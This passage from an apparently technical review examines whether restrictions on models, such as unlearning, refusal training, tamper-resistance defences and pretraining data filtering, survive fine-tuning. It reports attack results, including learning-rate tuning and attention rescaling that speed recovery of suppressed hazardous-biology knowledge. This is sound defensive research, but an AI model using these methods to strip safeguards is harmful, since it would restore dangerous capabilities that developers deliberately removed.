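Liu and colleagues also work out when a second set of labels for the same inputs helps. When both sets are equally noisy and have equal weight in training, the second set helps if and only if the squared transfer distance is less than twice the excess error from training on R labels alone. At an excess error of 0.1, the distance must be below about 0.45. As the learner gets more R labels, the second task must be closer to help.

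Mousavi Kalan and colleagues tested their distance on groups of ImageNet photographs, using small networks trained on features from a larger pretrained one. The distance from a network trained on cat breeds was 11.6 to dog breeds, 12.4 to big cats, 13.5 to butterflies and 16.4 to planes. The cat network's loss on the other groups rose with distance, except on dogs, which had the noisiest labels. In simulations with a large distance, extra A examples stopped helping after a point. Measuring the distance requires a trained model for each task, so it needs R labels.

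### Why the theorems do not certify a release

Like the impossibility theorems for learners without R labels, these lower bounds cover the worst case in a family of problems, which may be far harder than the R an attacker faces. A network with a million weights can have a VC dimension of a million or more, and the formula above then gives about ten million labels for an error of 0.1. Real networks reach a much lower error on MNIST with its 60,000 training images.

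The theorems also account only for samples from A and R, not for the released model. The developer may have trained it on far more A data than the attacker could collect, and its weights may hold information about R, as Deng and colleagues' last-layer tests on CIFAR-10 showed. A lower bound for learning from data alone does not apply to an attacker who also has such weights.

Recent papers study learning from weights directly. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, consider a linear task in which only $s$ of $p$ inputs matter. Pretraining has found all but $m$ of these, with the correct signs and no irrelevant inputs. Without noise, fine-tuning recovers the exact rule from a number of examples of order

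$$s + m \log p.$$

If 100 of a million inputs matter, this comes to about 170 when pretraining has missed five of them and about 1,480 when it has missed all 100. The fine-tuned model still has to learn the size of all 100 coefficients, but it has to search the full million inputs only for the five that pretraining missed.

The analysis also covers flawed starting weights, which are closer to a restriction. Training tends to preserve the signs of the starting weights, so wrong signs make recovery harder. With enough data and a strong enough signal, fine-tuning still corrects them and adds the missing relevant inputs before any new irrelevant ones. Irrelevant inputs that the model used at the start may remain. A developer who only flipped signs would therefore leave the attacker with much of the benefit of pretraining, at least in this simple model.

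*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for small nonlinear networks. The number of examples that fine-tuning needs does not depend on how many relevant features the network already has, while the number needed to learn from scratch grows with the total number of features. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, prove that better pretrained models reduce the labels needed for later tasks. All three results show that recovery can take few examples under their assumptions. A developer would instead need a proof that recovery from a given set of weights must take many.

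Assuming the best possible learner can instead underestimate how many labels recovery takes, because real fine-tuning can do worse. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026) model fine-tuning as a search for the best R predictor among those that do well on A. If every such predictor is bad on R, this search fails however many R labels it has, while training on R alone succeeds. In a practical version of this failure, SOPHON's network learned CIFAR-10 far more slowly than a fresh one.

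Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, calculate when the released features help and when they hurt. They pretrain a deep linear network on one function, then refit its last layer to another. The angle $\theta$ between the two functions measures how different they are. With $n$ labels and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is

$$\sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{n-2}.$$

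The table compares this with training from scratch for 500 inputs and a noise variance of 0.04. A model that always answers 0 would have an error of 1.

| R labels | From scratch | Last layer refitted, 30° apart | Last layer refitted, 90° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.02 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

At 30 degrees, the pretrained features help a great deal with 50 labels but hurt with 1,000. At 90 degrees, they hurt at every label count. A comparison at a single label count could therefore make the same restriction look strong or weak, depending on the count chosen. Tahir and colleagues also prove that distances between the datasets, such as the Wasserstein distance, do not always predict whether pretraining helps.

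### Measuring what a release is worth

A developer could estimate how many R labels a released model saves by plotting its error on fresh R data against the number of labels used to fine-tune it, and comparing this curve with one for a new network trained on the same labels. If the new network needs 1,000 labels to reach an error of 0.1 and the released model needs 600, the release saves 400 labels at that error. A third curve, for an unrestricted model, would show how much of that model's advantage the restriction removed. An ideal restriction would make the released model's curve match the new network's. Making the released model even harder to fine-tune wouldn't help, since an attacker could train a new network instead.

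The experiments described earlier do not provide these curves, because NTLBench's attacks use one label budget and Deng and colleagues tracked accuracy across training epochs rather than across label counts.

A developer cannot estimate the exponent $\rho$ from one release, because it describes how the benefit grows with the amount of A data. The developer would have to repeat the procedure on models trained with different numbers of A examples, applying the same restriction each time. By Hanneke and Kpotufe's formula, if the noise is similar in both domains, the number of labels saved should grow in proportion to $n_A^{1/\rho}$, where $n_A$ is the number of A examples. Suppose models trained on 10,000 and 1,000,000 A examples save about 316 and 1,000 R labels. The saving grows by a factor of about 3.2 when the A data grows a hundredfold, so $\rho$ is about 4.

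Such an estimate would describe one architecture and one training method. Hanneke and colleagues construct small networks whose exponent changes with their width, and they prove that a learner who does not know which size transfers best can be arbitrarily slower than one who does. Each curve should average several random draws of labels, and both the attacks and the from-scratch network need careful tuning at every label count. In Tahir and colleagues' model, the from-scratch network's error without regularization becomes enormous when the number of labels is close to the number of inputs, which would make the release look more valuable than it is. Poorly tuned attacks instead make the restriction look stronger than it is. Even with good tuning, the measured curve is only an upper limit on the labels an attacker needs, because a better attack could need fewer.

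## How well do restrictions on language models hold up under fine-tuning?

Most restrictions that developers add to a finished language model fail within tens of fine-tuning steps. Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data lasts longer, but how much longer depends on what the attacker trains on. The divergence and λ cannot explain the difference, because both are the same for a filtered model and an unfiltered one with the same architecture.

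### What each method changes

*Unlearning* starts from a finished model and trains it to do badly on one subject. RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, does this by disrupting the model's features. Let $z_\theta(x)$ be the features of a text $x$ at one of the model's earlier layers, and $z_0(x)$ the features the original model gave it. RMU, as Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond forgetting*, minimises

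$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\,\|z_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\,\|z_\theta(x) - z_0(x)\|^2,$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term sends every hazardous text to the same arbitrary point. The second keeps the features of ordinary text where they were. The result resembles non-transferable learning, which also tends to push R's features into a cluster away from A's.

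Nothing in this objective removes facts from the later layers. Dang and colleagues tested a close variant of RMU that changed weights in only three layers and cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.9% to 26.8%. When they cancelled the average change that unlearning had made to the features, accuracy returned to 62.8% without any retraining. An attacker would need the original model to find that change, and could simply use that model instead. But the recovery indicates that nearly all the knowledge was still in the weights.

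ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) is an unlearning method that works on the model's predictions. It trains the model to write about the restricted subject as a novice would.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, prepares a model for fine-tuning in advance, much as SOPHON does for image classifiers. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. Each round of training simulates several steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack $a$ on the current weights $\theta$, measures how harmful the attacked copy is, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm:

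$$L_{\mathrm{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L_{\mathrm{harm}}(a(\theta))\right].$$

Another term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text. The average covers only the attacks the developer chose to simulate, so a low $L_{\mathrm{TAR}}$ does not guarantee that the model will resist other attacks.

SEAM, a related defence, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It trains the model so that the gradient of the loss on harmful text, $g_h$, points in the opposite direction to the gradient on ordinary text, $g_o$. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ along $-g_h$ changes the loss on ordinary text by about $-\eta\, g_o \cdot g_h$, which is positive when the gradients oppose each other. An attacker who improves the model on harmful text therefore makes it worse on ordinary text, at least for the first small steps.

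Data filtering keeps hazardous text out of pretraining. The main open test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compares filtered models with an otherwise similar unfiltered one.

### What a WMDP-Bio score measures

Most of these studies measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions, so random guessing scores 25%. Biologists wrote the questions to cover knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

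A score above 25% doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore also used the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, with 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

O'Brien and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents with false biology to the training data. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false facts should not help a model answer correctly. They suspect that the biology-related text made it easier for the models to exploit shortcuts in the test.

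### Relearning at different speeds

In their paper on the limits of convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defences before presenting their own, which changes the curvature of the loss. They fine-tuned each restricted model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. Each run lasted at most 510 steps of six questions each, or three passes through the training questions.

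They repeated this at five learning rates, which set the size of each update. The rates ranged from the lowest at which the unrestricted model learned to the highest at which its training stayed stable. They stopped a run early if accuracy passed 60% or if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. Accuracies just above 60% in the table therefore reflect the stopping rule and may be well below what longer training would achieve.

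| Model | Accuracy at release (%) | Rate 10⁻⁶: steps (final accuracy, %) | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Llama | 48.2 | 93 (60.7) | 20 (62.9) | 10 (60.9) |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 (60.7) | 23 (62.1) | 20 (67.1) |
| RMU | 25.9 | 510 (55.8) | 30 (63.4) | 23 (65.1) |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | 510 (44.4) | 70 (61.6) | 50 (62.4) |
| TAR | 29.0 | 510 (30.7) | 66 (63.8) | 66 (61.8) |
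| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 40.8 | – | 510 (47.6) | 126 (61.8) |

The first five rows are Llama models with eight billion parameters. Gradient difference is a simple unlearning method that raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on ordinary text. Steps and accuracies are averages over three runs. With 255 test questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

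At the middle learning rate, an unrestricted model needs 20 steps. ELM adds three steps and RMU adds ten, so an attacker needs at most about 60 more questions to overcome either. TAR looks far stronger at the lowest rate, where its accuracy is 30.7% after 510 steps, barely above its starting point. At ten times that rate, its accuracy reaches 63.8% in 66 steps.

TAR may have resisted the slow attack partly because its weights could move only a little. Rosati and colleagues used AdamW, which changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Ignoring changes in the rate during a run, 510 steps at 10⁻⁶ let each weight move by about 0.0005 in total, while 66 steps at 10⁻⁵ allow about 0.0007. Limited movement can't fully explain the effect of the learning rate, though, because RMU fell short of 60% when its weights could move by 0.0005 at the lowest rate, but passed 60% when they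 could move by only 0.0003 at the higher one.

A certificate that TAR withstands 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would have been consistent with these results. It would not have helped the developer, because the attacker chooses the learning rate and can try all five with little compute.

The unrestricted model serves as a control, and its accuracy also rose, by 15 points in 20 steps at the middle rate. Those steps used only 120 questions, too few to teach much biology, and the test questions were different. Much of the gain probably came from learning how to handle this kind of test. Part of the "recovery" in the restricted models must have come from the same learning, but it can't account for all of ELM's rise from 20.4% to 62.1% in about as many steps.

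### Models that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers related to the WMDP-Bio questions. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final phase to a trained classifier and removed only about 5% of that phase's documents. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

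For comparison, they trained a model with the same architecture on the same number of tokens of unfiltered text. They also applied *circuit breaking* to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method scrambles the model's internal features for hazardous text after pretraining.

The fine-tuning attack ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the WMDP-Bio papers, which include the papers behind the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtered models resisted it more than an order of magnitude better than the circuit-broken ones, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

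This experiment has a control that most studies of language models lack, a filtered model that never learned most of the restricted subject. A model that had lost the subject through unlearning should take about as long to relearn it as the filtered model takes to learn it. The circuit-broken models learned it much faster, which suggests that they had kept much of what they appeared to have lost. Lee and colleagues' small-model experiments had a similar control, the oracle that never saw Korean. The Llama models in Rosati and colleagues' table have only an unrestricted control. The filtered model in the last row comes from a different base, so its 126 steps don't measure how long a Llama model would take to learn the subject for the first time.

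The comparison also tests what domain adaptation theory can explain. The model restricted by circuit breaking and the one restricted by filtering need very different amounts of fine-tuning to recover the capability, although λ and the divergence between the inputs are the same for both. No function of those two quantities alone could have predicted the difference.

The filtered model's 126 steps in the table seem to conflict with the 10,000 steps it withstood in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The main difference is that Rosati and colleagues trained it on test questions, while O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers. After 126 steps, which used at most 756 questions, the filtered model scored 61.8%. The unfiltered model had scored only about 50% on the public test before any attack. The filtered model probably learned to exploit the test's shortcuts, since it is unlikely to have learned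 more biology from a few hundred questions than the unfiltered model learned from full pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for an attack on their models' internal features that worked well on multiple-choice questions but not when the model rated each answer separately.

The 10,000-step attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and training from scratch is the upper limit on what recovery would require. The result therefore does not establish how much fine-tuning would eventually recover the restricted capability. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and many attackers could afford to run it for longer.

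Filtered models also can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

Filtering training data may work better for some restrictions than others. In a review of the field, Casper and colleagues conclude that its effects last longer when it removes a whole area of science or engineering. It does less to prevent toxic language or to make a model refuse harmful requests, and results for narrow scientific topics have also been poor. They cite one ineffective attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

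### Restrictions that only make a model refuse

Many defences train a model to refuse harmful requests without removing its knowledge. An attacker then only needs to change how the model responds, not restore a lost ability. Refusal is therefore closer to the relabeling problem, in which the information is present in the model but missing from the output.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences against tampering. For each model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that comply with a harmful request specifically and convincingly.

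The worst attack raised all 21 models above 0.74. Most of the study covered models with up to eight billion parameters, but models with 32 and 70 billion were just as easy to alter in a smaller set of tests.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three base models, in case the published versions were unrepresentative. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then weakened one attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the training examples harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this weaker attack, harmfulness on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 on every tuned model, so testing only the weak attack would have badly overestimated Booster.

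Rosati and colleagues found the same sensitivity to learning rates in their tests on harmful requests. RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to the features of harmful text, kept harmful answers to about 10% after 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate. At five times that rate, harmful answers passed 60% after 216 steps. An undefended model took 96 steps to pass 60%, and one protected by TAR took 103.

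Attackers may not need to fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM and tried two attacks that take little compute and involve no gradient-based training. On one set of harmful requests, combining the attacks raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% to 73%, and against TAR from 5% to 28%. This measure favors the attacker, because it counts a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. Even so, a certificate that covered every possible fine-tuning attack on these two models would not have covered these attacks.

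According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

### Damage that looks like resistance

A model can also resist fine-tuning because the defence has damaged its general ability. In *TamperBench*, the published TAR model was one of the few with any measurable protection. The worst attack reached a harmfulness score of 0.76 on it, compared with 0.88 on the undefended model. But even before any attack, TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced general ability on Llama models even more and still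 left harmfulness after attack at 0.70 or above.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) offers a way to detect this kind of damage. The method measures how much unlearning changes a model on three kinds of text: text about the hazardous subject, related material that the model should keep, and general text. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which indicates how sensitive the loss is to that weight. It compares these averages before and after unlearning.

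Twelve unlearning methods were applied to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and eleven of the resulting models underwent the same relearning attack. The table groups those eleven by how unlearning changed them.

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Hazardous-subject accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the subject, little on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
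| Large change on general text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The last column alone is a misleading measure of resistance, because it makes the first and last groups look the most resistant. The models in the first group regained nothing because they had lost nothing. Those in the last group had collapsed. Their accuracy on hazardous questions had fallen to chance, but they had also lost much of their general ability, and their perplexity on general text had risen by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. RMU and Adaptive-RMU, which had kept the model working, regained 27 and 30 points.

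The attack tended to recover more accuracy in models whose internals had changed more on hazardous text (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the eleven models). Models that unlearning hardly changed also had little accuracy to regain, so the correlation doesn't show that large internal changes make a model easier to repair. Ataee and Triantafillou don't treat a large change as evidence of lasting removal either.

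These results suggest that slow recovery in a relearning experiment counts as resistance only if, before the attack, the model had lost the restricted ability and kept its general ability. The collapsed models had not kept their general ability, so an attacker would choose another model.

### Does recovery spread from one subject to another?

When an attacker fine-tunes a model on one restricted subject, R, the original domain adaptation theorem bounds the model's error on another, N. The error on N is at most the error on R plus the two subjects' joint error and half the divergence between them. If the subjects are close and one model can do well on both, restoring performance on R must also restore it on N. If they are far apart, the theorem doesn't determine whether recovery spreads.

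An early experiment of this kind was Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. If the models recovered the second set, that knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the retraining data did not contain it. A model that had never learned the second set could do little better than guess, so the design has something close to a never-trained control built in.

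The theorem could not have predicted recovery in such a test. A large network can memorise one set of facts without learning the other, so half the divergence between the two sets is 1, and the bound on error is too high to be useful. This is true even if the two sets look alike to a human reader.

Dang and colleagues tested whether recovery in one subject spreads to another. They used a single unlearning run to suppress both hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in a seven-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on five texts from one subject. They tried pushing the features in four directions during unlearning: one random, and three associated with truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. Before unlearning, the model scored 63.9% on the biology questions.

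| Direction used in unlearning | Biology accuracy after unlearning (%) | After five biology texts | After five cybersecurity texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| Truthfulness | 29.7 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Sentiment | 26.5 | 29.1 | 27.6 |
| Refusal | 26.2 | 44.8 | 28.1 |

With the random direction, fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts restored the model's performance on biology almost as well as fine-tuning on five biology texts. The cybersecurity texts cannot have taught the model biology, so the fine-tuning must have restored access to knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. One likely reason is that the same disturbance suppressed both subjects, so undoing it for one largely undid it for the other.

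The spread was weaker in the opposite direction. Five biology texts raised accuracy on cybersecurity from 25.3% to 33.6%, compared with 43.3% before unlearning. This recovered 46% of the lost accuracy, whereas cybersecurity texts recovered 84% of the accuracy lost on biology. The HΔH-divergence is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference by itself. Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent can differ by direction, but it also depends only on the domains and on $H$.

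The other rows of the table are a more serious problem for any explanation based on the inputs. The divergence and λ are the same in each row, yet the five cybersecurity texts raised biology accuracy by 31 points in one row and by 1 to 5 points in the others. The way the developer suppressed the subjects evidently affected how far recovery spread. A divergence computed on the released model's features could in principle reflect this, but it would not account for the features after fine-tuning.

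The theorem's limit is also too loose to be informative here. The smallest upper limit on λ that the experiment provides is the sum of the original model's errors on the two subjects, 0.361 + 0.567, or about 0.93. After the random-direction model was attacked with cybersecurity texts, its error on cybersecurity was 0.577. Adding these gives a limit of about 1.5 on its biology error, even if we set the divergence to zero.

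Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of general articles, did not restore either subject in Dang and colleagues' tests, which used up to 1,000 texts. But training on the same collection quickly undid circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The models and the amount of training differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. The second result shows that training data can undo a restriction on hazardous biology even when the data is far from that subject.

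These experiments measured how far recovery spread, but did not use an estimated divergence to predict the spread beforehand. A direct test would take many pairs of restricted subjects, estimate the divergence between the two subjects' features in each pair, predict which pairs would recover together, and then fine-tune the model on one subject from each pair. It would need to cover several unlearning methods, since the method made a large difference in Dang and colleagues' results. It would also need a model that had never learned the other subject, to measure how much of the improvement came from practice with the test.

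## Can any measurement at release certify slow recovery?

A developer would like to determine, from a measurement of a finished model, the minimum number of updates that recovery will take. In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues prove that the amount of information the model still carries about the restricted task can't provide this minimum by itself. Two models can give the same outputs, and so carry the same information, but recover at very different speeds. The same argument applies to the errors and divergences of domain adaptation theory.

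Recovery speed here means the hitting time $\tau(\theta)$, the number of updates that a fixed attack on a release with weights $\theta$ needs to lower its loss to a chosen threshold. The developer measures a statistic $\gamma(\theta)$ of the release. A certificate is a function $B$ such that $B(\gamma(\theta)) \leq \tau(\theta)$ for every release in a stated class.

### Equal outputs, unequal recovery

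In a Transformer, each attention head uses the product of a query matrix and a key matrix to compute how strongly one token influences another. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the product, and therefore every output, unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, described a similar rescaling in networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones alone. Multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by the same constant preserves the outputs but changes the gradient, and can make the loss's curvature arbitrarily large.

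The equality is mathematically exact, and it held almost exactly when *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tested attention rescalings on several trained models. The predictions differed only in one layer of one GPT-2 model, where rounding changed the top prediction at about 0.05% of positions.

Training does not preserve the equality. If a matrix is $c$ times larger, its gradient is $c$ times smaller, so a step of gradient descent changes the matrix $c^2$ times less relative to its size, and the partner matrix $c^2$ times more. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that no standard optimizer corrects for this at a fixed learning rate, though optimizers such as Adam reduce the factor from $c^2$ to about $c$. In one test, Kim continued training a language model of 124 million parameters from its original weights and from a rescaled copy with almost the same starting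 loss. After 5,000 steps, the original had a perplexity of 20.84 and the copy 24.62, averaged over seven runs.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this affects recovery. Its input $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is $X$, and the model outputs $abX$. The attacker reduces the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$ by gradient descent with step size 0.1 and stops when the loss is at most 0.005. In each release below, $ab$ is 0.01, so the outputs have the right sign but only 1% of the correct size.

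| $a$ at release | $b$ at release | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 15 |
| 3.16 | 0.00316 | 1 |

Rescaling helps only up to a point. With $a$ at 10 and $b$ at 0.001, the first update takes $ab$ to 9.9, well past the target of 1, and training diverges.

Any statistic computed from outputs has the same value for all three releases. A certificate based on that statistic must promise the same minimum for all three, so it can promise at most one update, even if the developer releases the first model. In general, if a statistic doesn't change under function-preserving reparameterization, a certificate based on it satisfies

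$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \leq \min_{\theta' \sim \theta} \tau(\theta'),$$

where $\theta' \sim \theta$ means that a reparameterization of this kind turns one set of weights into the other. This is the reparameterization ceiling.

The ceiling holds even if the attacker never rescales, because the statistic is the same for all these releases. An attacker who does rescale can replace a slow release with a faster one before training. For attention, this takes a single pass over the query and key matrices and needs no data. However, rescaling has no effect on an attack that leaves both matrices frozen.

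### Zero information and one update

The ceiling matters because removing all the information does not make every equivalent model slow to recover. Rosati and colleagues show this with a one-weight model that outputs $aX$, where the right answer is again $X$. The developer releases it at $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 for every input and carries no information about the label. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and its gradient at 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 takes $a$ to 1, where the loss is zero. Adding a separate weight for the allowed task, which the attack does not change, lets the model keep that ability throughout.

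The step size is ideal for this problem. With a step of 0.1, reaching a loss of 0.005 takes 22 updates, but the attacker can choose the step. A more serious limitation is that an untrained model could also start at $a = 0$ and would recover equally fast. The from-scratch ceiling is therefore one update, and no restriction could have made recovery slower.

Their experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, is closer to a real restriction because the attacker benefits from compute-intensive pretraining. They trained a classifier on the model's frozen features to sort news stories into four topics. They set one of the classifier's matrices to zero, which made its internal representation the same for every story. Retraining that matrix brought validation accuracy to 70% after a median of one update, and accuracy on held-out stories reached 85% by the end of the attack.

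Shrinking the features that feed this matrix slowed recovery without changing any output at release. Median recovery took 11 updates with the features at an eighth of their original size and 306 at a fiftieth. At slightly smaller scales, none of the five runs recovered within 500 updates. But scaling the features by a factor $s$ is exactly equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $s^2$, so the attacker can cancel the slowdown by raising the rate.

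Recovery can be fast even when no label information survives in the features, as the two-weight model shows. Suppose $a$ is the first layer, $b$ is the second, and the model is released at $a = 0$, $b = 1$. The hidden value $aX$ and the output are then always 0, so neither carries any information. One step of size 1 still moves the weights to $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and reduces the loss to zero.

At $a = 0$, $b = 0$, the outputs and the information are the same as before, but each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero. Gradient descent never changes the weights, and the hitting time is infinite. A certificate that depends only on information must hold for both releases, so its lower bound on recovery time can't exceed one update. The second release isn't secure either, because an attacker can change the weights slightly before training. From $a = b = 0.1$,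 recovery takes 34 updates, as in the table.

### Information about the training data

For data filtering, Rosati and colleagues use a different quantity, the mutual information between the weights and the harmful dataset. This is zero if the developer draws that dataset independently of the safe data and then removes all of it. The model can still be quite capable in the subject, because safe data may teach the same skill. For example, the ordinary network that Wang and colleagues trained only on computer-generated digits classified 60.4% of MNIST images correctly, though its weights carried no information about those images.

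The information can also be at its maximum while recovery time varies. Rosati and colleagues analyse a one-weight model trained on one harmful example and many safe ones. Each safe example shrinks the trace of the harmful one but never erases it, so the sign of the final weight always reveals the harmful label. With a step size of 0.5 in pretraining and 0.1 in the attack, recovery to a loss of 0.005 takes 16 updates if the harmful example came last and about 22 if it came long before the end.

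The difference is modest because the order of the examples affects only the loss at which the attack starts. In two experiments with Pythia-160M, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data came later in training, most clearly for news classification. Those experiments illustrate the effect of order but do not show that the information in the weights stayed equal, because they did not measure it.

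### Rescaling a filtered language model

Rosati and colleagues then applied attention rescaling to the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates, using plain gradient descent on small batches, and held back 100 questions for testing. The figures below are averages over three runs, except the last column, which gives medians.

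| Model | Final training accuracy (%) | Final held-out accuracy (%) | Updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow it | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to speed it up | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model trained about as fast as the unfiltered one. When the unfiltered model was slowed, it trained more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had seen all the hazardous text. Ranking two models by how fast they recover under one attack therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the data that filtering removed.

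Rosati and colleagues go further, suggesting that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one allows for parameterization. The experiment is too limited to support that. The near-equality is in training accuracy, which is measured on questions the model has practised. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind. With only 100 questions, each held-out figure has a standard error of about five points, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to substantial.

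Only the filtered model was sped up in this comparison, too. By the logic of the ceiling, the fastest version of each model should be compared, and a rescaling that speeds up the filtered model might also speed up the unfiltered one. Kim's method could partly address this by rescaling each pair of matrices until the two have equal size, which gives all versions of a model that differ only in these scales the same starting point. Balancing both models this way before the attack would remove one arbitrary difference between them, though the balanced versions may not be the fastest.

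The experiment also used only one attack budget, one optimizer and one learning rate. Rosati and colleagues had found in their earlier paper on convergence rates that tripling the learning rate was enough to bring the same filtered model past 60% test accuracy. Tuning the rate might therefore achieve much of what rescaling did. Rescaling would probably also have a smaller effect with AdamW, which many attackers use, because the relative change in step size is then about $c$ instead of $c^2$. Finally, training on test questions is a different attack from O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers.

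### Rescaling after unlearning

In a second experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a small text classifier, to recognise four topics in the same collection of news stories. They then scrubbed its ability to tell world news from business news by pushing its features for those stories towards its features for sports and technology stories. Accuracy on the two restricted topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on the other two was 96.3%.

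They also estimated the usable information about the restricted labels that a simple classifier could extract from the final features. Scrubbing lowered this estimate from 0.457 to 0.115 in natural-log units, slightly below the 0.140 of a network with random weights. The scrubbed network still recovered after an average of only 252 updates over three runs, while the random network had not recovered after 1,000.

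In one of those runs, they attacked the scrubbed model with and without rescaled attention, using the same batches and the same three learning rates. Recovery took 280 updates without rescaling and 25 with it. The two versions started with identical outputs and hidden features, so no measurement of those outputs or features could have predicted the difference. This was a single run, and both versions recovered fastest at the highest of the three rates, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

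The original pretrained BERT model, which had no training on news topics, learned the restricted distinction in 75 updates. An attacker would therefore do better to start from that public model than from the scrubbed one as released, although the scrubbed model becomes the better choice with rescaling.

### Divergence and λ under the same ceiling

Rosati and colleagues discuss only mutual information, but their argument also applies to domain adaptation theory. A model's errors on A and R depend on its outputs, while the HΔH-divergence and λ depend on the two domains and the hypothesis class. Rescaling the weights changes none of these quantities, so a certificate computed from them can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest equivalent model.

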